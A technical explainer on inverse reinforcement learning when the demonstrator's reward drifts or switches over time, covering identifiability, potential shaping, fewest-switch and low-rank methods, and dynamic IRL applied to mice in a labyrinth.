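# Inferring changing goals from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning with time-varying or switching rewards

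## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and where a changing reward enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer goals from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an animal, a person or a machine (the demonstrator) and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. Engineers use these methods when a goal is easier to show than to write down, and neuroscientists use them to estimate what an animal is seeking.

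Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inverse reinforcement learning to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a cost function from optimal control. In the 1970s, economists took up the similar problem of estimating what people value from what they choose. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the economic and machine-learning literatures have since arrived at much the same equations. The largest published application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

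Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed throughout the observed behaviour. A thirsty mouse that drinks and then heads home does not fit that assumption. A smaller body of work, much of it on mice in mazes, lets the reward drift (change gradually) or switch (change abruptly) while the demonstrator is acting. It builds on the fixed-reward methods, so those come first.

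### A corridor with water at one end

Take the simplest possible maze, a corridor of eleven cells numbered 0 to 10, with the mouse's home in cell 0 and a water spout in cell 10. The standard description of such a setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The states are the cells.
- The actions are a step towards the water and a step towards home.
- The transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of landing in cell $s'$ after taking action $a$ in cell $s$. On a dry floor every step succeeds; on a slippery one perhaps nine in ten do.
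- The reward function $r(s,a)$ says how much the mouse is taken to want each state or state-action pair.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, water ten steps away counts for about a third of water here and now.

"Markov" means that the next cell depends only on the current cell and action. A trajectory is one recorded run of cells and actions. In the usual set-up, the observer has some trajectories and knows every part of the process except the reward.

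### From reward to behaviour and back

To infer a reward from actions, the observer needs a rule that leads from rewards to actions. Most of the methods discussed here build that rule from the soft Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a').$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in cell $s$ and continuing sensibly afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in cell $s$. Textbook planning sets $V(s)$ to the largest of the $Q$ values. The log-sum-exp is a smooth substitute that stays close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest and rises a little above it when several are about equally good (two actions worth 1 each give 1.69). Since the value of each cell depends on the values of its neighbours, an algorithm starts from a guess and applies the two equations repeatedly until the values barely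 change.

The Boltzmann policy then turns values into choices:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}.$$

The mouse's choice probabilities depend only on differences in $Q$. If a step towards the water is worth 2.2 more than a step towards home, the mouse steps towards the water nine times in ten. If the two are worth the same, it is equally likely to take either. Larger rewards make its choices more consistent, so the formula needs no separate parameter for how erratic the mouse is.

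The randomness in the demonstrator's choices has two explanations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a demonstrator that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. This lets the observer treat a poor move as a random mistake, and no possible action has probability zero. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see part of what motivates them, so their choices look random. Under a particular assumption about the hidden part, both explanations lead to the same formula.

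Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning runs this machinery backwards. Write the reward with adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance one number per cell, and choose the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The algorithm guesses a reward, solves for the policy, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the reward and repeats. Gleave and Toyer derive the direction of the adjustment. When the reward is one number per cell, the slope for a cell is the (discounted) number of visits in the data minus the number expected under the current reward. If the mouse spent longer at the spout than expected, the algorithm raises the reward for the spout.

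The name comes from an older derivation of the same result, which looks for the most random policy among those whose expected visit counts match the data. The version given here is maximum *causal* entropy. An earlier form scores whole paths by their total reward. The two forms agree when actions have deterministic outcomes, but when outcomes are random, as on a slippery floor, the earlier form can imply a demonstrator that is too risk-seeking. With either form, many rewards generally tie for the best fit, as Cao and colleagues proved.

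### One reward for two goals

Suppose the mouse walks ten steps to the water, drinks, and walks ten steps back. It makes one decision each way in each of the nine cells between the ends, for a total of eighteen. Suppose it steps towards the water with probability 0.9 while thirsty, and towards home with the same probability once it wants to go home. A model that includes this change in goal gives those eighteen moves a probability of $0.9^{18}$, or about 0.15.

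If the reward is fixed and the run has no foreseeable end, the implied policy is the same on both visits to a cell. The best-fitting probability of a step towards the water is then one half, and the probability of the eighteen moves falls to $0.5^{18}$, about one in 262,000. A reward only at the water gives them a far lower probability, about 4 in 10 billion, because half the moves go away from it. The fitted reward therefore makes the two ends equally attractive. A mouse simulated from that reward would keep changing direction in the corridor, which the real mouse did in neither phase.

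The visit counts explain why. The fitting procedure matches totals, and apart from the discounting of later visits those totals carry no record of which came first. (A fixed reward can produce behaviour that changes over time if the run has a known end, but then the approaching deadline causes the change and the goal stays put.)

Simulations show the same blending. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent on a five-by-five grid that heads for the far corner but may give up and go back, with a 30% chance of changing policy each time it hits a barrier. When they fitted a single reward with their own solver, the resulting policy mixed both goals but was closer to the policy for reaching the corner. A single reward fitted by maximum causal entropy gave a policy that resembled neither of the agent's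 two policies.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) learned rewards in an open grid where the appeal of a home cell and a water cell varied over time, then used those rewards to predict behaviour in a grid with added walls. On their log-likelihood score, where closer to zero is better, the true reward scored −1.250 and their time-varying estimate −1.252. The fixed reward scored −1.324, even though they gave that method the true locations of home and water. Reusing the old policy unchanged, without inferring a reward, scored −1.285. The differences are small in absolute terms, but the fixed reward did worse than the copied policy, and the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should transfer to new surroundings better than copied behaviour does.

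Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, found that a time-varying reward predicted held-out paths of mice in a labyrinth much better than fixed-reward methods did. Some of such a gap can come from the fitting algorithm. On their grid, Zhu and colleagues' solver predicted better than the method of Ashwood and colleagues even when each had only one goal.

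### Between demonstrators, between trajectories, within one trajectory

Rewards can vary in several ways, and the easiest case is variation between demonstrators. For example, one person in a railway station wants to catch a train and another wants to meet a friend. If the observer knows which behaviour belongs to which person, inferring each person's reward is a separate fixed-reward problem.

Variation between whole trajectories is harder when nobody has labelled them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. They sort such trajectories with expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and re-estimating everything that depends on them. The observer first fixes a number of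 clusters, each with its own reward parameters $\theta_j$ and its own share $\rho_j$ of the data. The guessing step computes the probability that trajectory $i$ belongs to cluster $j$:

$$z_{ij} \propto \rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{trajectory } i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s).$$

The re-estimation step sets each share to the average of these probabilities and refits each reward by inverse reinforcement learning, with the trajectories weighted by $z_{ij}$. The two steps repeat for a set number of rounds. Bayes' rule can then give the probability that a new trajectory came from each known intention. The method doesn't use the driver's identity, so it puts two drivers with the same goal in one cluster and splits a driver's trajectories between two clusters if the driver had different goals on different days.

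The product in that formula runs over the whole trajectory, so a single reward has to account for every move in it. The mouse in the corridor changes goals partway through, so its round trip is about equally improbable under a "water" cluster and a "home" cluster. Adding a third cluster would only bring back the compromise described above. The observer could split the trip at the moment the goal changed, but that moment is part of what the observer is trying to infer.

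Rewards that change within one trajectory, the subject from here on, therefore need their own models. Ashwood and colleagues let the reward drift, while Zhu and colleagues let it switch between a few fixed rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a dependence on what the animal did earlier. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest framework, which covers both switching and gradual change. Applied to mice hunting crickets, the framework identified a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a single trial.

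### Does the demonstrator see the change coming?

Once the reward carries a time index, $r_t$, the soft Q-function becomes ambiguous. The value of an action depends on the value of the cell it leads to, and the equation has to specify which reward sets that later value. There are two usual answers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{foreseen:}\quad & Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\\
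\text{unforeseen:}\quad & Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t}(s')
\end{aligned}
$$

Both lines use $V_t(s) = \log\sum_{a'}\exp Q_t(s,a')$ and differ only in the subscript on $V$. With $V_{t+1}$, the demonstrator knows its whole schedule of future rewards and plans for it. The values are computed backwards from the last step, so each reward influences every earlier decision. With $V_t$, the demonstrator plans at each moment as if its present reward would last forever and replans when the reward changes, so its policy at time $t$ depends on $r_t$ alone.

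The choice of subscript can reverse the predicted direction of movement. Suppose a mouse is in cell 5, halfway along, and will be thirsty for three more steps before it wants to be at home. If it foresees this change, it has every reason to turn for home at once, because it cannot reach the water in time. If it does not, it will probably walk three cells towards the water and then turn round. An observer who wrongly assumes that the mouse lacks foresight will conclude that it already wanted to be home at the first step, and will date the switch three steps too early. An observer who wrongly assumes that the mouse has foresight will have to explain the three steps towards the water as chance or as the result of some attraction in cells 6 to 8 that does not exist.

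Work on finite horizons, where a run has a known last step, uses the foreseen version. Cao and colleagues write the recursion with a time-dependent reward and $V_{t+1}$, and Shehab and colleagues build their search for the fewest reward changes on that recursion. Most of the animal models instead assume that the demonstrator does not foresee changes in its reward. Ashwood and colleagues use the same $t$ on both sides of their equation. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) does the same in its reward formula, which subtracts the discounted value of the next state at time $t$ from quantities fitted to the behaviour. In the switching model of Zhu and colleagues, each goal has its own Q-function, computed only from that goal's reward (with an ordinary maximum inside the recursion and the Boltzmann rule outside it). The model estimates how likely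 the mouse is to switch goals, but does not include that probability in the mouse's planning. A model could also assume that the demonstrator knows how likely a switch is but not when it will come. The demonstrator would then average the next value over the goals it might have by then.

Which version suits a mouse is not clear. Ashwood and colleagues argue that thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions. If they also change slowly compared with how far ahead the animal plans, treating the present reward as permanent does little harm. But in their fits, the reward for home overtook the reward for water about six one-second steps into a trip, and each mouse made over a hundred trips, so it could have learned to anticipate such a regular change.

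The choice may also affect comparisons between methods. Shehab and colleagues generated their test behaviour from an agent with foresight and reported that the method of Ashwood and colleagues transferred less well than their own. Part of that gap may come from the mismatch in planning assumptions, and part from the much smaller number of demonstrations that Ashwood and colleagues' method received. The two recursions agree when $\gamma$ is zero, because the agent then does no planning, and they nearly agree when the reward is constant and the end is far away. In other cases, behaviour alone cannot show which recursion is correct if the reward may take any form. The results of Cao and colleagues imply that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some sequence of rewards under either recursion.

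## Checking whether a change of reward can be identified

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the model's assumptions. Before claiming that a mouse changed its goal, an observer should check that the reward is identifiable, because otherwise it stays ambiguous however many trajectories they collect. A reward that may change freely at every step is not identifiable, and the derivation of that result shows which extra assumptions or experiments would help.

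### Every policy has many explanations

Take a demonstrator that foresees its future rewards and whose run ends after $T$ steps, so that $V_T = 0$. The logarithm of the Boltzmann policy is $\log \pi_t(a\mid s) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$. Substituting the formula for $Q_t$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')] + V_t(s),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$. Unlimited data would give the observer the first term. The other two contain the demonstrator's own values, which nobody observes.

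Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can put any numbers in their place. Choose a function $\nu_t(s)$ for every step, with $\nu_T = 0$, and define

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s).$$

A demonstrator with this reward behaves exactly as observed. The proof works backwards from the final step. Suppose the values at step $t+1$ equal $\nu_{t+1}$, which is true at $T$. Then $Q_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s)$. The log-sum-exp of this over actions is $\nu_t(s)$, because the action probabilities add up to one. So $V_t = \nu_t$, the implied policy is $\pi_t$, and the same argument applies to the previous step. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward sequence, and together the choices cover every sequence that fits the observed behaviour.

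Any two of these sequences differ by a term of the form $\delta_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}(s')]$, known as potential shaping. This term adds a bonus for the current state and subtracts the expected discounted bonus for the next one. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel on average except for the one at the starting state, which no action can change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to continuous states and actions. They showed that, apart from situations that never arise, two time-varying rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Economists already knew the fixed-reward version, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

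### A planner who seems to lose interest

Suppose a planner is in one of two places, A or B, and can stay or go to the other. The run lasts two steps, with no discounting. Each step that begins in B gives a reward of 2, and each step that begins in A gives 0.

At the last step, the choice of action no longer affects the reward, so a planner at A goes to B with probability 0.5. At the first step, going to B means spending the last step there, which is worth 2 more than spending it in A, so the planner goes with probability 0.88. A planner that starts in B likewise stays with probability 0.88 at the first step and 0.5 at the last. The reward is the same at both steps, and the behaviour changes only because the run is about to end.

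An observer who instead sets $\nu$ to zero everywhere infers the reward $\log \pi_t$. At the first step, an action that leads to B then has a reward 2 higher than one that leads to A. At the last step all actions have the same reward, so the planner appears to have wanted B at first and later stopped preferring it.

The disagreement is over one number, $d = \nu_1(B) - \nu_1(A)$, the advantage of being in B when the last step begins. The data determine only the total attraction to B at the first step, which is 2. Of that total, $d$ is anticipation and $2-d$ is immediate reward for heading to B. With $d=0$, interest in B disappears, and with $d=2$, the reward can be constant. With $d=5$, the immediate reward for heading to B is $-3$, but the planner goes there for the advantage of 5 at the next step, so its interest in B seems to rise.

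Setting $\nu$ to zero is common. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one that looks only at immediate reward. The discount factor adds another ambiguity. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites Magnac and Thesmar for the result that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless the researcher restricts preferences. In the example, a planner with $\gamma = 0.5$ who values B at 4 makes the same choices.

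### Why a changing reward is harder to identify than a fixed one

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. So if the reward is fixed and the horizon is infinite, $n$ numbers remain undetermined. If the reward can change, $n$ numbers are undetermined at every step. On a five-by-five grid, that is 25 undetermined numbers for a fixed reward and 1,250 for a reward that can change over 50 steps.

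The contrast between fixed and changing rewards is greater when the run has a known end. Cao and colleagues show that a fixed reward is then often identifiable up to a constant. The same reward has to explain behaviour at every distance from the end, and the way choices change as the end approaches shows how much the demonstrator values future states. Their result requires that the demonstrator could be in any state just before the end, and that different action sequences divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways. The A and B example meets both conditions. Requiring the same reward at both steps forces $d=2$, and B is worth exactly 2 more than A. If the reward can change freely, the way choices change near the end no longer provides this information.

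A freely changing reward can also fit any behaviour, so no data could rule it out. A fixed reward in the example is testable because it requires the log-odds of choosing B to fall by the same amount from both places. If a planner at B had stayed with probability 0.5 at both steps, no fixed reward would fit, and the observer could conclude that something had changed.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator has foresight. Most of the animal models assume it has none, in which case a change of policy always means a change of reward. That makes change easy to detect, but the inference can be wrong if the demonstrator does have foresight. For the planner at A, we would infer a change that never happened. Even when the demonstrator has no foresight, the change of policy shows only when the reward changed, not what the new reward is, since $n$ numbers per step are still free.

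### Assumptions that restore an answer

Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang explains that in a well-known model of bus maintenance, the cost of replacing an engine is known in advance and the other payoffs follow from it. Kang calls this a normalisation, because the model can still represent any preference over actions. But it can affect whether the reward appears to have changed. Setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both places and at both steps makes $d$ zero, so the planner again seems to lose interest in B. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a finding by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki that such normalisations cause important biases in forecasts that involve new transition probabilities or a new discount factor.

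Methods for changing rewards usually restrict how the reward can change. They may assume that it switches rarely, combines a few underlying features, or moves smoothly, as in dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. In the example, choosing the fewest switches or the smallest step-to-step change correctly gives the constant reward. But a planner who earned 2 for heading to B at the first step and nothing at the last would make identical choices, and both rules would wrongly give the constant reward again. Choosing the simplest history that fits is reasonable only if there is some other reason to expect simple histories.

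### Changing the environment

A known change in the environment can provide evidence, whereas these rules only provide a preference. Suppose the door between A and B now jams half the time, and the planner knows it. If B is worth 2 throughout, trying to go there is now worth only 1 more than staying, and a planner at A tries with probability 0.73. If the planner instead likes heading to B at the first step, the probability remains 0.88. Observing this one new probability therefore determines $d$.

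*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for identifying a fixed reward. Writing the reward formula for each of two environments and setting the two expressions equal gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank $2n-1$, which a researcher can check before collecting any behaviour. On a grid of 100 cells, two levels of random slipping (40% and 20%) were enough to meet this condition. If the researcher has to estimate the transition probabilities, the matrix must meet the condition by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

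An experimenter who can design the environments can identify more of the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that observing a demonstrator who never errs in a few well-chosen environments is enough to recover a fixed reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. With a Boltzmann demonstrator, the frequency of errors also determines the scale.

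These results need the same reward in both environments, which makes them difficult to apply when rewards change. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) likewise requires competing firms' payoffs to stay fixed while the rules around them vary. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator while its environment changes, but also with a fixed reward. If an experimenter opens a new passage just as a mouse stops being thirsty, the effects of the two changes on its behaviour are confounded. To separate them, the experimenter would have to alternate mazes much faster than thirst changes, or repeat the same course of thirst in each maze.

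Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments identifies the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves regardless of everything else, such as the weather or a clock. For example, adding the same bonus to every cell at noon changes no choice in any maze, so one number per time step is always undetermined. An observer might learn that water became more rewarding relative to home, but could never learn that the reward in every cell rose by the same amount.

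Knowing which quantities make up the reward can make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of corporate investment with 400 states, where productivity varies regardless of what the firm does. They found a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The reward became fully identifiable once they specified that it combined three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment).

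### Searching for the fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues give an exact algorithm that implements the preference for rare switches. Given the policy at every step, it searches for a reward sequence that explains the policy with the fewest changes.

Working backwards, the algorithm finds the longest final stretch of the run that a single fixed reward can explain, records a switch at the start of that stretch, and repeats on the remaining steps. To test a stretch, it solves linear equations in which the reward is the same at every step and the values $\nu_t$ are free. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, a two-step stretch gives 250 equations in 175 unknowns, so a stretch that contains a real change will almost always fail the test. The algorithm finds each boundary by repeated halving, which takes about six tests per switch in a 50-step run.

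There are two reasons why this greedy search cannot miss the best solution, as greedy searches often do when an early choice spoils later ones.

1. If one reward explains a stretch, it also explains every shorter piece of it.
2. Whether a fixed reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the values carried in from later steps. Suppose those values change by $\delta(s)$. Add $\delta(s)$ to the values throughout the stretch, and add $\delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s')]$ to the reward at every step. The policy is unchanged, and the new reward is still constant.

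(The proof that Shehab and colleagues print adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would stop it from being constant. Adjusting it at every step repairs the proof.)

No other solution can place its last switch earlier than the greedy search does, because its final stretch would then be longer than the longest possible. The same argument applies to each earlier switch in turn. After any given number of switches, counted back from the end, the greedy search has therefore reached at least as far back as any other solution, so no other solution can cover the whole run with fewer switches. If several solutions tie for the fewest switches, the greedy search reports the earliest dates.

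The second reason also applies to recordings that stop too soon. The formula sets $\nu_T = 0$, which is wrong if the demonstrator was still planning ahead when the recording ended. *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2020) shows that payoffs are then not identifiable, and that predictions for changed transition probabilities generally aren't either. The minimum number of switches is unaffected, because unknown final values change which rewards fit each stretch but not which stretches a fixed reward can explain.

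### How much data the search needs

An observer must estimate the policy from trajectories. Shehab and colleagues tested how much this worsens the results on a windy five-by-five grid, using runs of 50 steps with five true switches at random times. They drew the first reward for each state-action pair at random between 0 and 1. At each switch they added random amounts, whose upper limit rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over the run. They repeated the test with ten reward functions.

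The score was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. Here the items are time steps and the groups are the intervals between switches. The index counts the pairs of steps that the true and estimated divisions both put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random grouping averages 0. A method that finds no switches also scores 0.

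| Trajectories | Adjusted Rand index (mean) | Switches found (mean; true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

These numbers are far beyond any animal experiment (each mouse in the labyrinth data made a little over a hundred trips) and most conceivable studies of people. The method needs so much data because it estimates a separate set of action probabilities for each of 25 cells at each of 50 steps, without sharing data between neighbouring steps. Methods that assume more about how rewards change can pool data across time and need much less.

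The search errs on the side of too few switches because it allows for sampling error. If it had to match the estimated policy exactly, random noise would look like a change at nearly every step. So Shehab and colleagues let each log-probability vary within a band. For a cell visited $m$ times at a given step, the estimated probability of an action is off by at most

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{2}{1-c}}$$

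with confidence $c$, which they set to 0.9999. The band for the log-probability is roughly $\epsilon$ divided by the probability itself. If 200,000 trajectories spread evenly over the grid, each cell gets 8,000 visits per step, and an action with probability 0.2 has a band of about ±0.14. With 8 million trajectories the band shrinks to ±0.02. The smallest reward changes in the test were at most 0.1, so at 200,000 trajectories they could disappear inside the band.

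When the bands contain the true policy, the search cannot report more than five switches, because the true history, which has five, is one of the candidates. It can easily report fewer, since wide bands also admit simpler histories. In the tests it never reported too many. A reported switch is therefore fairly good evidence of a change, provided that the demonstrator plans as the model assumes. Failure to find a switch is weak evidence that none occurred, unless the data are plentiful. A demonstrator that plans differently could produce false switches, which these tests could not reveal because their data came from the model itself.

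### Looking for a few features

Rewards that change at every step can still have a simple structure. For example, an animal's reward might always be a mixture of "home is good" and "water is good", with only the proportions changing. Shehab and colleagues write $r_t = U\alpha_t$, where the columns of $U$ are the features and $\alpha_t$ holds their weights at time $t$. The features, their weights and the number of features are all unknown.

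Searching for $U$ and $\alpha_t$ together is hard, so they work with the rewards directly. The reward at each step becomes one column of a matrix, which has 125 rows and 50 columns on their grid. If every reward mixes the same two features, the matrix has rank two. The task is then to find the lowest-rank matrix that explains the policy. That is still difficult, so instead of the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values, they minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm makes the problem convex, so standard solvers can find its minimum, and the solution tends to have low rank.

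Neither criterion separates a constant reward from a changing one in the example of the planner at A. A constant reward for B gives a matrix of rank one, and so does a reward that vanishes after the first step, since that is a single feature with weights 1 and 0. The nuclear norm is lower for the wrong answer. Its minimum is 2.83 for the constant reward and 2 for the vanishing one, because a reward that is present at only one step adds less to the sum. Two steps is an extreme case, but the example shows that "few features" and "few switches" are different assumptions and can give opposite answers about whether anything changed.

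Shehab and colleagues tested the relaxation on the 50-step grid, with the weights on home and water following a random walk. The method recovered both features and how their weights changed over time, but the result had to be aligned with the true features before the two could be compared. Any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" span the same rewards, so the method finds the space of possible goals but does not determine which features in it are home and water. An observer of a real animal could not do this alignment, because the true features would be unknown.

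### Predicting behaviour in altered grids

Potential shaping cancels only under the transition probabilities used to compute it. A reward built on the wrong $\nu$ reproduces the original behaviour perfectly but can fail when the environment changes, as in the jammed-door example. It is therefore useful to test an estimated reward in a new environment.

The nuclear-norm method produced the learned reward that did almost as well as the true one in the grid with added walls. Shehab and colleagues also tried it in a grid with sticky cells, where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. There the true reward scored −1.222, the learned reward −1.244, the old policy −1.302 and a fixed reward −1.328. The learned reward closed about 73% of the gap between reusing the old policy and using the true reward, and the fixed reward again did worse than reusing the old policy.

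A learned reward can transfer well and still be wrong. Rolland and colleagues derive a rank condition for transfer that is weaker than the one for identifying the reward. In a windy grid where the reward was unidentifiable, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to predict the best behaviour under new patterns. Shehab and colleagues' scores support their estimated reward only in the respects tested by adding walls and sticky cells. They also gave the method the exact policy from the open grid, so the scores do not show how well a reward learned from a realistic number of trajectories would transfer.

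## Fitting rewards that drift smoothly

When a reward drifts smoothly, neighbouring time steps have almost the same reward, so a model can pool their data and needs far fewer trajectories than a method that searches for the fewest switches. Ashwood and colleagues based dynamic inverse reinforcement learning on this idea, assuming that an animal has only a few goals and that the strength of each changes slowly.

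### A reward made of weighted maps

A goal map gives every state a fixed reward. Each map has a weight that changes over time, and the reward at any moment is the weighted sum of the maps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Here $u_k(s)$ is the value of map $k$ in state $s$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. In the corridor, a water map could be 1 in cell 10 and a home map could be 1 in cell 0, with each map 0 elsewhere. If the water weight goes from 3 to 1 and the home weight goes from 1 to 3, the mouse heads first for the water and later for home, although neither map has changed.

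This is the same mixture of features that Shehab and colleagues search for, but they start from a known policy. Ashwood and colleagues fix the number of maps $K$ and fit everything to recorded trajectories. To do that with little data, they add a random-walk prior on the weights:

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Each weight equals its previous value plus a random change, typically of about $\sigma$. The prior makes increases and decreases equally likely, so the data determine whether the inferred thirst rises or falls.

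A separate reward for every state at every time would need $|S| \times T$ numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $T$ the number of steps. Using $K$ maps with time-varying weights needs only $(|S|+T)K$. On a 25-cell grid over 50 steps, two maps reduce the count from 1,250 to 150. The random walk reduces the effective number further, because weights at neighbouring steps can't differ much.

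The reward in this model depends only on the state, which removes most of the ambiguity described in the previous section. Potential shaping adds $\delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s')]$ to the reward. If the reward does not depend on the action, this term must be the same for every action in a state. In a maze where every step succeeds and one of the actions is to stay put, $\delta$ must then be equal in neighbouring cells and so throughout the maze, which leaves only a constant undetermined. The argument assumes that the discount factor is known and that the mouse lacks foresight. It fails if mice care about the actions themselves, for instance if they dislike turning round.

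### Fitting maps and weights in turn

The maps and the weights multiply each other, so the fitting procedure alternates between them:

1. Start from random maps and weights.
2. Compute the reward at each time step, solve the soft Q-equations and obtain the policy. The model gives the mouse no foresight, so each time step is a separate planning problem and a computer can solve them all in parallel.
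3. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded actions more likely, with a penalty on the sum of the squared map values.
4. Hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights to make the actions more likely, with a penalty that comes from the random walk.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

Written out, the penalty in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{k}\Big[\alpha_{k,1}^2 + \sum_{t\ge 2}(\alpha_{k,t}-\alpha_{k,t-1})^2\Big].$$

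The penalty squares the changes, so it favours many small steps over one large one. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the value Ashwood and colleagues chose for thirsty mice, the penalty for a weight that drops by 2 is 32 units of log-likelihood if the drop happens in a single step and 4 if it is spread evenly over eight. Data can outweigh this difference, since the penalty applies once and every trajectory adds to the likelihood. With 160 trajectories, the model infers a sudden drop if it improves the fit over the gradual one by more than about 0.18 units per trajectory.

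Different fitted values can produce the same behaviour. Adding the same constant to every state's reward at a given time step doesn't change behaviour, and neither does doubling a map and halving its weights, since the reward stays the same. The height of a weight curve therefore means little without its map.

The maps can also mix, like the features that Shehab and colleagues recovered, and the two penalties do not always determine the right mixture. Both penalties are sums of squares, so rotating the maps and weights together leaves them unchanged when every map has the same $\lambda$ (the strength of the map penalty) and the same $\sigma$, as in the fits of Ashwood and colleagues. The total reward is therefore better determined than its division into a motive for water and a motive for home.

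Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. Water was more rewarding than home for about 25 steps, but home was more rewarding by the end of the 50-step run. They fitted the model to 160 trajectories and held out another 40. After alignment, the recovered maps and weight curves closely matched the true ones. The search for the fewest switches needed millions of trajectories, so although the tasks differ, the extra assumptions clearly reduce the data needed by a large amount. The simulation also suited the method, because the agent planned as the model assumes, its weights came from the same kind of random walk, and the fit used the true values of $\gamma$ and $\sigma$.

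### Mice in a labyrinth

The real data came from Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Their maze is a branching set of corridors with 127 nodes (63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends), and a short tunnel connects it to an ordinary cage. The researchers put one mouse at a time in the cage, opened the tunnel and left the animal alone in darkness for seven hours while an infrared camera filmed it from below.

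Ten of the twenty mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only from a port at one of the dead ends. The port gave a small drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. The other ten had food and water in the cage and got no water in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, and Rosenberg and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

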